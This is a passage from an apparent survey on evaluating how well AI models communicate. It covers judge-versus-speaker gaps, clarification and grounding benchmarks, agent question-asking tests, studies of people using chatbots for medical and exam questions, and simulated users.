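Sieker and Zarrieß conclude that many models are much better at judging than at producing. Chance explains a good part of this gap. A model that judges false assumptions by choosing among three labels would get a third of them right just by guessing, while a model that answers freely has no such help. After correction for chance, Mistral's 33% becomes 0 and Llama's 44% becomes 0.16, the same as its score as a speaker. Llama's 51% on deduction is about what guessing between two labels would get. Some low scores come from answers in the wrong format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got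 5% as a judge of deductions because the researchers' program could parse only 5% of its verdicts.

The choice between two words gives the fairest comparison of models as judges and as speakers, since both roles have two options. Ten of the 14 models did better as judges, some by a wide margin. Qwen3 14B got 98% as a judge and 42% as a speaker. Models tended to write "a" whether or not it fitted, perhaps because "a" had already appeared in the story, and many scored no better than chance when the right word was "the". But nearly all of them noticed the mistake in a finished sentence, so testing them only as judges would have missed an error that users would see in the assistant's messages.

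GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with perfect word choices and less reliable verdicts. Developers have since replaced both, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on their successors. Even within one model, a correct verdict did little to predict correct wording on the same item. GPT-4o chose the correct word in 64% of the items it had judged correctly and in all of those it had judged wrongly, though the second group was small. The link was strong on one of the two sets of false assumptions, where GPT-4o rejected the assumption in 97% of the items it had judged correctly and in 3% of the others.

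### Checking the judge

A model's skill at writing messages is not evidence that it can judge them, and a model that judges well in one task may not do so in another. GPT-4.1, which Yu and colleagues used to score explanations of what a speaker meant, judged 99% of the word choices correctly and 41% of the deductions. M-Prometheus 14B, a model built for judging, got 80% and 43% right. Before trusting a judge, an evaluator needs to test it on messages from the same task that people have already marked.

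The sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's totals. Let s be the share of good messages that the judge accepts and t the share of bad ones that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share m of all messages, the true share of good ones is

q = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

Suppose s and t are both 0.86, and 90% of one assistant's messages are good, compared with 80% of another's. The judge will accept about 79% of the first assistant's messages and 72% of the second's, so the measured gap is seven points instead of ten. Applying the formula to the acceptance rates recovers the ten-point gap.

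It does so only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both assistants. A judge that favors its own style, or clues that suit a language model, will accept too many bad messages from one assistant. The evaluator should have people mark a sample from each assistant and work out s and t separately for each.

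## Testing shared understanding over several turns

Even a carefully worded message is sometimes misunderstood, and then the next few messages decide whether the user gets what she wanted. Suppose she has two budget drafts and asks an assistant to shorten "the second one", and it shortens the wrong draft. She writes "no, the one for the board". The assistant names the file it now thinks she means and shortens that, and from then on both of them call it "the board draft". A test made of single questions stops at the first mistake, so it can't show whether the assistant asks when it is unsure, signals what it has understood, repairs a misunderstanding, or picks up a short name once both sides know what it refers to.

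Adding turns to a test doesn't guarantee that it measures shared understanding. The scoring guide in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) separates memory from grounding. A benchmark gets one point out of two if later turns merely depend on earlier ones, and two only if it scores how the system establishes, maintains or repairs shared understanding. If a user mentions a nut allergy at the start and asks for a cake recipe ten turns later, an assistant can pass a one-point test by remembering the allergy. A two-point test might check whether the assistant asks if coconut is a problem.

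### Three choices when designing a task

Fried and colleagues name three design choices that affect which of these skills a task brings out:

| Choice | Simple version | Rich version | What the rich version brings out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each party can see | Both see everything | Each sees only a part | Pooling information, taking the other's view into account |
| Whether roles are equal | One instructs, the other follows | Either can propose, ask or object | Planning together |
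| Whether the exchange repeats | One message | Many messages in both directions | Questions, repairs, shorter names |

When the parties see different things, they may also reach a false agreement, in which both wrongly believe they have settled something. If the user has Monday's version of a slide deck open and the assistant has Tuesday's, she can ask it to delete the third slide and it can report that it has, without either noticing that they meant different slides. A test in which both parties see the same deck would not produce this error.

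The third choice has a middle setting, in which the speaker can see and respond to what the listener does, but the listener can't talk back. Fried and colleagues found that tasks with several rich settings draw out the widest variety of pragmatic behaviour, but they mark only one of the ten datasets in their overview, PhotoBook, as having all three. Tasks with equal roles are harder to design, and when the partners fail, it is harder to tell which one was at fault.

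### Whether descriptions get shorter

In PhotoBook, pairs of people have repeated conversations about photographs. Fried and colleagues give an example in which "the strange bike with three wheels" becomes "strange bike". The pair has formed a small convention, and the short name works because they have already used the longer one.

The usual test for this is a repeated reference game. In the version in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), both players see the record of all earlier rounds, and every image is the target once per block of rounds, in random order. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that over the blocks, human speakers give shorter descriptions and listeners become more accurate. An evaluator needs to track both, because shorter descriptions aren't evidence of shared understanding if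 listeners are making more mistakes.

Outsiders have trouble with the short names. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of twelve abstract shapes a describer meant, using messages from earlier games. When the earlier messages in a game were missing or out of order, accuracy generally fell from round to round, as the descriptions became more peculiar to each pair. This suggests that testers could check whether an assistant has formed a convention by showing its late messages to someone who missed the early ones. If the newcomer understands them as well as the original partner did, the messages were short and clear and didn't depend on a convention.

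Further training on ordinary human conversations significantly improved how well models formed conventions in the repeated game, although the training never included the game. An evaluator can fill each role with a person or a model to find out whether a poor result comes from the describer or the guesser. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) tested all four combinations in live conversations.

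An assistant that works with someone for weeks also has to carry the names they have agreed on from one session to the next, usually in a compressed note rather than a full transcript. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) addresses whether shared understanding survives this compression. A note that the user "discussed a budget table" preserves the topic but loses the agreement that "the clean table" means the one without last year's figures. An evaluator can test for this loss by opening a new session and asking for the clean table.

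### How often models asked in 2023

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds of grounding act: asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging. They took 100 conversations from each of three datasets, one of emotional support, one of English lessons and one of attempts to persuade someone to donate. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the human and the model messages.

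| Share of messages (people / GPT-3.5) | Clarification | Follow-up | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.1% / 0% | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% |
| English lessons | 3.8% / 0.6% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% |
| Persuasion | 0.3% / 0% | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. In one lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" to check what she means. GPT-3.5 instead congratulated her on the responsibility.

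The acknowledgement column exaggerates the gap because the researchers counted a message only if it did nothing but acknowledge. Models write long replies, and a long reply that began with "I see" didn't count. The clarification column doesn't have this problem, but people also rarely clarified.

Shaikh and colleagues also report that the preference-optimisation stage of training reduces grounding acts, but their figures for two versions of a Mistral model are more mixed. In the emotional support conversations, the preference-optimised version asked fewer follow-up questions (16% of messages against 20%) but gave more acknowledgements (19% against 12%). A prompt meant to close the gap raised GPT-3.5's follow-ups to 42%, far above the human rate, but its clarifying questions to only 1.2%. Prompting a model to ask more questions can therefore add many follow-ups but few of the clarifying questions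 that prevent misunderstandings.

### What logs of real conversations show

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed 55,344 real conversations from WildChat and 13,100 from Bing Chat, both of which ran on OpenAI's models. For comparison, they used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns.

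Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2% of theirs. The paper's headline finding, that language models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, is based on these rates. But this compares assistants with users, who have a different role in the conversation. In MultiWOZ, where people played both roles, users clarified in 3% of turns and assistants in 2%, the same rate as the chatbots.

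The chatbots may still have clarified too little, because there were more misunderstandings to resolve. Their users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of turns, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ, and began 10.7% of WildChat sessions by restating a request from the previous half hour. The comparison is rough because, as the researchers acknowledge, the tasks differ. The contrast is sharper for follow-up questions, of which users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. It is also sharper for excess information, with 45% of the chatbots' turns giving more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% of the human assistants' turns.

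Misunderstandings also tended to persist. On WildChat, 12% of opening messages were attempts to fix a misunderstanding, and after one such message there was a 30% chance that the next would be another. Early failures may cause later ones, but a hard task or a user who writes unclearly would produce the same pattern.

### RIFTS, a test of when to ask

From the WildChat logs the same researchers built a benchmark, RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages from real users:

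1. They trained a small model to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user's next message would build on the reply, correct it, clear something up or do none of these.
2. They kept messages that this forecaster had classified correctly and with the most confidence, in roughly equal numbers for the four outcomes.
3. A model under test replies to each message, and GPT-4o-mini labels the reply. The model should ask a follow-up question where the user was going to build on the reply, and a clarifying question where the user was going to correct it or clear something up. Otherwise it should do neither.

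| Model | RIFTS score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% |
| o3-mini | 25.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask when a forecaster predicts a need | 54.5% |

In the test portion, 139 of 578 messages call for no question, so an assistant that never asks one would score 24%, which is about what most of the models got. This is a better comparison than random choice, which would score 33%. The models were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on about 2% of the rest.

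How bad that is depends on the answer key, which has several weaknesses. "What causes tailbone pain?" is marked as needing a clarifying question, yet an assistant could reasonably list the common causes and then ask about a recent fall. A request to predict the result of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion is included partly because models at the time couldn't look up current information, but an assistant that can search the web should answer it. The forecaster was also weak. Given one message that led to a certain outcome and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. And since a similar forecaster signaled when Llama should ask, part of Llama's 54.5% comes from agreement between the two forecasters.

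All of these models are old. An evaluator who runs RIFTS on a current assistant should report the four categories separately and read the replies to the "clarify" messages to check whether any good answers lost points.

### Agents that have to ask before they act

Failing to ask a question does more harm when the assistant is shopping or sending email for someone. For *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built 516 tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. They started with tasks an agent could finish alone, then removed or changed something so the agent had to consult the user. The request might fit two different notes, the email address might not exist, or the user might want to approve a purchase under certain conditions. Some tasks instead test whether the agent asks needlessly, by including a condition for confirmation that hasn't been met.

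A language model plays the user. It holds a short list of questions with their answers and deflects anything that isn't on the list. Because the researchers know which questions are necessary, they can compute two scores:

- **Interaction recall** is the share of the necessary questions that the agent asked.
- **Interaction precision** is the share of the agent's questions that were necessary.

Suppose a user writes "move my dinner with Anna to Friday". The address book has two Annas, the restaurant is full on Friday, and the only similar one nearby charges a deposit. The agent therefore needs to ask which Anna the user means, what to do about the full restaurant, and whether the deposit is acceptable. Suppose it picks the second restaurant without asking, then asks four questions: which Anna, whether the deposit is acceptable, what time dinner is (which the calendar shows), and whether to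 tell Anna about the change. It has asked two of the three necessary questions, so its recall is 67%. Two of its four questions were necessary, so its precision is 50%.

The question about telling Anna was considerate, but it lowered the precision. Chen and colleagues prefer recall because nobody can list every reasonable question in advance. But an agent that asks about everything would score well on recall alone, so an evaluator needs both measures. A task counts as a success only if the agent reaches the right result and has asked every necessary question.

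The best agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, working by writing code:

| Why the agent needs the user | Tasks completed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request can't be carried out as stated | 61.8% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| The request has several readings | 50.0% | 61.8% | 48.4% |
| The user wants to approve something | 60.8% | 75.1% | 64.1% |
| Two or three of these at once | 35.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
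| All tasks | 48.6% | 69.4% | 59.9% |

Recall is lowest for requests with several readings. A plausible reason is that an impossible request often produces an error, which prompts the agent to ask a question, while an ambiguous one lets it carry on with the wrong note without noticing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an even wider gap, at 80.4% against 51.0%. The software around the model also matters. When Opus 4.7 called the apps' functions directly instead of writing code, it completed only 27.3% of the tasks.

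Most of the difficulty came from having to involve the user. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of tasks normally and 78.1% when given all the user's answers in advance. It didn't have to ask any questions in the second condition, so part of the gap comes from easier scoring. With a user who refused to answer anything, GPT-5.5 still reached the right result in 12.8% of tasks, and in 24.5% of the ambiguous ones, which shows how often an agent can succeed by guessing. The researchers also saw agents ask a good question, get a clear answer and then overlook a requirement from the original request.

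The simulated user was mostly reliable. Only 4 of the 312 replies the researchers checked were wrong, and GPT-5.5 scored between 39.2% and 44.5% depending on which model played the user. But the simulated user is more patient than many people would be after four questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how many questions real users would tolerate.

### When each party knows something different

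In AppWorld-UL the user can supply the missing information, but in many kinds of teamwork nobody has all of it. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, studied this with a block-building game. Three directors each see one side of a target structure, and a builder who sees none of it follows their instructions to place the blocks. Language models played all four roles.

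A single GPT-4.1-mini builder that could see all three sides added 62 percentage points to the share of the structure completed within 20 turns. When directors gave the instructions and everyone could still see everything, the gain was 10 points. When each director saw only one side, it was 6. Having to communicate seems to have hurt far more than splitting up the information, but much of the drop from 62 to 10 points may come from losing the list of three correct moves that the single builder got at every turn.

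The researchers tie the result to Grice's maxims through a definition of a fully usable instruction. Everything it says must be true of what the director sees, and it must say something that the board doesn't already show. It must also score 1 on the following ratio, where U is the set of facts that the message conveys under all its possible readings, D the facts the director knows and W the facts already true on the board:

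|U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D \ W)|

The numerator counts the correct facts in the message. The denominator counts everything in the message and everything the director knows that the board still lacks, counting any overlap once. If three facts are missing and the message conveys two of them and one false claim, the ratio is 2/4. If the message correctly names only the next block, the ratio is 1/3. A human director would usually name one block at a time, so this definition is stricter than Grice's maxim of Quantity.

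Its predictions still held up fairly well. False descriptions and irrelevant instructions, such as those from a director whose side was already finished, did the most damage. Long messages hurt the weaker builder, GPT-4.1-mini, but barely affected GPT-5.4-mini. Putting two instructions in one message, which the researchers treated as a breach of Manner, made almost no difference. This suggests that evaluations of an assistant should focus more on whether its instructions are true and still relevant than on whether they are tidy.

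Prompting the builder to consider the maxims raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points with GPT-4.1-mini directors, a borderline result (p ≈ 0.05). It made no clear difference with GPT-5.4-mini directors. The prompt helped only when the builder could use a tool that estimated how far each instruction would advance the structure towards the goal. A real listener has no such tool, so the gain isn't good evidence of pragmatic skill. The study also had no human participants, and most of the models were small.

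### Guiding someone through a room

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an assistant in smart glasses that sees what its user sees and talks her through a task. In each of the 120 tasks, the assistant gives advice in words, a simulated person acts on it, and the software checks whether the right objects end up in the right places.

| Kind of task | Example | Claude Fable 5.1 | Best other model |
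|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choose the cheaper of two quotes | 85% | 70% |
| Prevention | Remind the user of an open window before she leaves | 50% | 35% |
| Finding | Locate tools stored earlier in another room | 40% | 35% |
| Accessibility | Help a blind user clean a kitchen with broken glass | 30% | 50% |
| Planning | Cook for guests with allergies in 30 minutes | 25% | 25% |
| Guidance | Put away 14 chemicals safely | 20% | 20% |

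Claude Fable 5.1 did best overall, passing 41.7% of the tasks, and none of the other eleven models passed more than a third. There are only 20 tasks of each kind, so a five-point gap within one kind is a single task. Models did well when one good judgement was enough and badly when they had to follow progress over many steps.

In 70% to 86% of failed tasks, depending on the model, the assistant's first error was one of perception or memory, such as misreading the scene or losing track of where something had gone, rather than one of communication. Some memory errors may come from the set-up, because the assistant received at most 32 images per turn and many had to be left out in long tasks. Letting the models keep written notes raised their scores on prevention and finding by 5 to 15 points but didn't reliably help elsewhere.

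Communication still mattered, since in 13.6% of Fable 5.1's failures the first error was that it didn't turn the goal into steps the person could follow. Wang and colleagues argue that weak communication held back GLM 5.3 Flash, which passed 30.0% of tasks. It nearly matched Fable's average across nine capabilities but scored 69.8% on communication, against Fable's 79.6%. The argument is weak, because GPT-5.5 also passed 30.0% of tasks despite scoring 78.0% on communication. More encouragingly, some models asked the person to look around the room or turn a package over to show its label, without being instructed to.

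The simulated person succeeded every time with a perfect assistant and never without help, so the score depends on the assistant. But the simulated person was instructed to follow the assistant's guidance rather than its own intentions. A real user might close the window without being told, or ignore a correct instruction that sounded odd.

### Asking a model to write the user's next turn

A simpler way to look for awareness of the other party needs no simulated user. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had a model answer a question and then write the user's next message. A language model judge counted that message as a genuine follow-up if it reacted to something specific in the answer.

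The eleven open models rarely produced a follow-up when they always chose the most likely next word. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school maths problems rose with size from 41.6% to 96.8%, while the follow-up rate on the same problems never exceeded 1%. Most Qwen models repeated the original question. The gpt-oss models mostly restated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote out a plan as if it were still the assistant.

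Shekkizhar and colleagues call the missing quality "interaction awareness". In some models, the follow-up rate depends on the conversation. When the researchers cut off the end of GLM-4.7's answers, giving a user reason to complain, its follow-up rate rose from 1% to 55%. Qwen3.5-27B's rate stayed at 0% on the cut answers, but it rose from 0% to 22% on the uncut answers when word choice was more random. A model with a 0% rate may therefore still be able to write a follow-up, even though a follow-up isn't its most likely continuation.

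There are simpler explanations for the low rates. Someone who has received the correct answer to a sum often has nothing to add, and the judge marks a new question as a failure. The researchers give no human rate for these problems, so a normal score is unknown. Developers also train chat models mainly to write the assistant's side, often on exchanges with a single question and answer. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that this may explain the results and reply that the probe is meant to reveal such effects of training. This is a fair defence of the probe as a measure of what training has done, but it doesn't establish that a model which writes poor user turns will also misjudge its users when it writes the assistant's turns.

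The judging also makes the results less certain. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 90% of examples, but gpt-oss-120b's rate on a set of health conversations fell from 21.2% to 4.8% when the researchers replaced a smaller judge with this one. The judge accepted one passage as a genuine user turn when gpt-oss-120b was continuing its own chemistry reasoning.

Training a small Qwen model for collaboration raised its follow-up rate on two benchmarks from 1–2% to 46–48%, but its maths accuracy fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. A gentler method kept the accuracy and raised the rate to about 10%. The researchers didn't test whether either version was a better partner. A natural next experiment is to run the probe and AppWorld-UL on the same models and see whether the models with more genuine follow-ups also ask more of the necessary questions.

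## Testing with real users

The simulated users in these tests answer when asked and mostly do what the assistant suggests. Real people leave out details that seem unimportant, skim long replies and sometimes ignore good advice. To find out how much this matters, an evaluator has to give people a task and an assistant, then check their results.

The score of people using an assistant is hard to interpret on its own. If they get 60% of the questions right, the assistant may answer only 60% correctly when tested alone. It may also answer them all correctly alone but fail to communicate many of the answers to users, or people may get 60% right without its help. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator needs answers to the same questions from the assistant alone, from people alone, and from people using the assistant.

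| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Model alone and people alone | Whether people have anything to gain from the model |
| People using the model and people alone | Whether the assistant helps them |
| People using the model and the model alone | How much of the model's ability fails to reach the final answer |

The last comparison comes closest to isolating communication. A model tested alone receives the full question, whereas a person using it has to decide what to tell it, understand the reply and choose an answer. A participant in a hurry may also settle for the first answer, so the evaluator should keep the transcripts, which show whether the right answer ever came up.

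The evaluator also has to decide what people working without the assistant may use. Almost any competent assistant will look helpful if they have only their own knowledge. If they can use a search engine, the comparison shows what the assistant adds to the help they already have.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested medical advice with real users. They preregistered the human study and recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios, written as if the symptoms were their own. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

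Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

Three randomly assigned groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model from Cohere that searches the internet. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

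| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

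The models could do the task better than most people, but giving people a chatbot did not improve their answers. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with a chatbot, and did about as well at choosing a service.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between models alone and people using them in identifying conditions. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that names five has more chances of a match. The choice of service doesn't have this problem, and the gap there is smaller. Models alone averaged 56.3%, while people using them scored less than 44.2%. For Llama 3, the gap was not statistically significant.

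The table shows that the models named a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, which suggests that they didn't get all the information they needed. Also, in at least 31 of every 100 conversations with GPT-4o, the model named a relevant condition but the participant's answer did not include one.

The models gave participants little help in choosing among the suggested conditions, so this second loss was not only the participants' fault. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

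The researchers also read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one seems to have held back information to test the model. The models also made mistakes, and two focused on a minor detail, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia". Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

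### Why exams and simulated patients missed this

Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers an explanation. In a benchmark case, somebody has already taken the patient's account and picked out the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

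Simulated patients were a poor guide to how real people would do, even though they have to describe their symptoms in conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. For 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did, whereas real people varied. Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be hard for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

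The participants weren't ill, though. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be frightened or in pain. The study can't show which of these differences matters more. All three models are now old, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether users would benefit.

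### Turning a benchmark into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) applied the design to 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. In the main study, 650 people answered some questions on their own and others with the help of GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They could talk to the chatbot however they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

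Here the chatbot did help. When people answered a question first without it and then with it, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This is much better than in the medical study, but the people working without the chatbot had no search engine, and a multiple-choice question is easier to relay to a chatbot than a set of symptoms.

A model's score when tested alone was still a poor guide to how well people would do with it. When the model had to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks require, its score differed from its users' scores by 21 percentage points on average. When it could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the gap came from the test format. The choice of model also mattered less when people were involved. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models were tested alone, but by only 5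 to 9 points when people used them.

Only 34% of conversations followed the sequence assumed in benchmark testing, in which the user gives the model the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer.

The study's most striking figures concern conversations that went wrong even though GPT-4o could answer the question. Chang and colleagues selected them in two steps. They took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts alone, and from those they kept only the conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer. That left just over 300 conversations:

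| What GPT-4o gave the user | Share of these conversations |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% |
| No clear answer | 43% |
| A wrong answer | 21% |

The selection left out every conversation that ended well, so the table doesn't show how common failures were, and 36% is not GPT-4o's overall rate of correct answers. In most of these failures, the user never received the right answer. In 69% of them, the user's first message was not a close rewording of the question, and often it left out something essential.

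The filter doesn't completely rule out the model's own mistakes. A model that is right 98% of the time on a question has a 36% chance of getting it right 50 times in a row (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Some of the wrong answers may therefore be ordinary mistakes, and the second step increases their share by keeping only failures. GPT-4o also labelled its own replies.

Conversation sometimes helped the model as well. On questions that GPT-4o nearly always got wrong alone, it gave the correct answer in 49% of the conversations in which the user chose the right option. In others of these conversations, the user spotted the model's mistake.

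### Sorting the causes

A wrong final answer can have several causes, and only some are failures of pragmatic competence. The checks below can help distinguish them.

| What went wrong | How to check | Is it a pragmatic failure by the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| The user left something out | Add the missing detail and run the model again | Only if a competent person would have noticed the gap and asked |
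| The model misread the message | Ask several people what the user meant | Yes, as a listener |
| The model worded its answer badly | Ask new readers what the reply recommends | Yes, as a speaker |
| The user disregarded a good answer | The new readers understand the reply, but the user chose something else | No |
| The model got a fact wrong | Give it the complete question alone | No |

Omissions are the hardest to classify. If a user asks about a headache and doesn't mention a stiff neck, the assistant can't know about it, but a nurse would ask. In the older chat logs, assistants asked for clarification in only about 2% of their turns.

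ChatBench's three categories don't correspond exactly to these causes. The 36% who received the correct answer may have ignored it or missed it in a long explanation. Some of the 43% who got no clear answer had asked for only part of what they needed, and a reply to that part may have been reasonable. In the medical study, fixing on "Saudi Arabia" was a misreading, but giving opposite advice to two people with the same symptoms looks more like inconsistency than misunderstanding.

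### Coding a transcript

Suppose a participant's scenario describes a stiff neck and a headache that began within seconds and is the worst of her life. She should go to hospital at once. She tells the assistant that she has had a bad headache since dinner and asks whether it could be stress. The assistant replies that stress is a common cause, recommends rest and water, and mentions migraine. Its last sentence warns that a sudden, severe headache with a stiff neck needs emergency care, but she chooses self-care.

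| Part of the transcript | Evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Her message | It leaves out the sudden start and the stiff neck | User left something out |
| Start of the reply | It answers the question about stress without asking how the headache began | Assistant failed to ask |
| End of the reply | The warning that fits her case comes last, after the reassurance | Assistant worded its answer badly |
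| Her final choice | She received a description of her own symptoms and didn't act on it | User disregarded good advice |

All four codes are defensible, so the evaluator needs a rule for choosing the main cause. One option is to pick the earliest point at which a competent human adviser in the assistant's place would have prevented the mistake. Here that point is the assistant's failure to ask, which is a pragmatic failure. If the assistant had asked and she had said that the headache came on slowly, the main cause would have been her answer. This rule is based on what the assistant could have done, so evaluators who use it will attribute more failures to the assistant than if they started with the user's first omission. The evaluator should choose a rule before reading the transcripts and publish it with the results.

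Coders also need a procedure for disagreements. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had two people code every conversation separately. The coders read what the user had wanted before they read the transcript, and in doubtful cases they wrote one sentence pointing to the evidence. They then compared codes and discussed the differences until they agreed. An evaluator should report how often the coders agreed before this discussion, because agreement afterwards is guaranteed.

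### Simulating difficult users

Studies with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so evaluators look for substitutes, such as making simulated users less cooperative. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, built RUT-Bench from 234 tasks, such as booking a room, in simulated software. Each task comes in seven versions, one with a cooperative user and six with different kinds of difficult user, for 1,638 items in all. The best of 19 models, GPT-5.4, completed 37.3%.

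| User's behaviour | Average success of five leading commercial models |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 42.9% |
| Switches goals | 39.3% |
| Impatient or hostile | 38.1% |
| Gives too much information | 35.9% |
| Sets contradictory conditions | 33.7% |
| Mentions options that don't exist | 31.8% |
| Leaves out necessary details | 23.5% |

Missing details hurt the models' performance by far the most, while rudeness had little effect. But the models also failed more than half of the tasks with cooperative users, mostly because they carried out steps in the wrong order. A low overall score is therefore weak evidence of poor communication, and the drop in score from the cooperative version is more informative.

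The overall score also weights difficult users heavily. They account for six-sevenths of the items but only 22.6% of the 1,000 real conversations that the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify. If the items matched the proportions in those conversations, GPT-5.4 would score about 42% instead of 37.3%.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote the users' messages, which may not capture how people really behave. The messages are also fixed in advance, with fewer than two per task on average, and the assistant is meant to infer missing details from the context. An assistant that asks a sensible question may therefore get no useful reply and lose the point. The test is better at showing whether a model can infer missing details than whether it knows when to ask.

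Simulated users can also make an assistant look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which volunteered more information and never got annoyed. When GPT-4o played the user, 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that an agent's success rate could change by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately hard ones. Simulated users were a particularly poor substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

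When Chang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o simulator on real conversations, the correlation between its results and real users' results on each question rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. Llama's score alone already correlated at 0.61, however, so the simulator added little for that model. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants trained with one simulator did less well with others, and that this drop matched what happened with real people. This suggests that evaluators should not test an assistant only with the simulator its developer used for training.

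### Predicting what users will like

Another substitute is a model that predicts satisfaction. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, trained one on logs from a Chinese assistant. They used cases where users had asked the assistant to regenerate a reply, and assumed that users preferred the second version. The researchers then tested the model on 800 pairs of replies for which they knew or inferred the user's preference.

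| Judge | Picked the preferred reply |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Best general-purpose model, prompted to judge | 65.3% |
| Trained model | 76.9% |
| Trained model with a profile of the user | 81.9% |
| Human annotators | 82.7% |

The profile included age group, region, education and how often the user gave negative feedback. It helped mainly when the replies differed in style, and the dialogue alone doesn't show which style a user likes. The main lesson for evaluators is that a general-purpose model is a poor predictor of users' preferences, even when it is a strong assistant.

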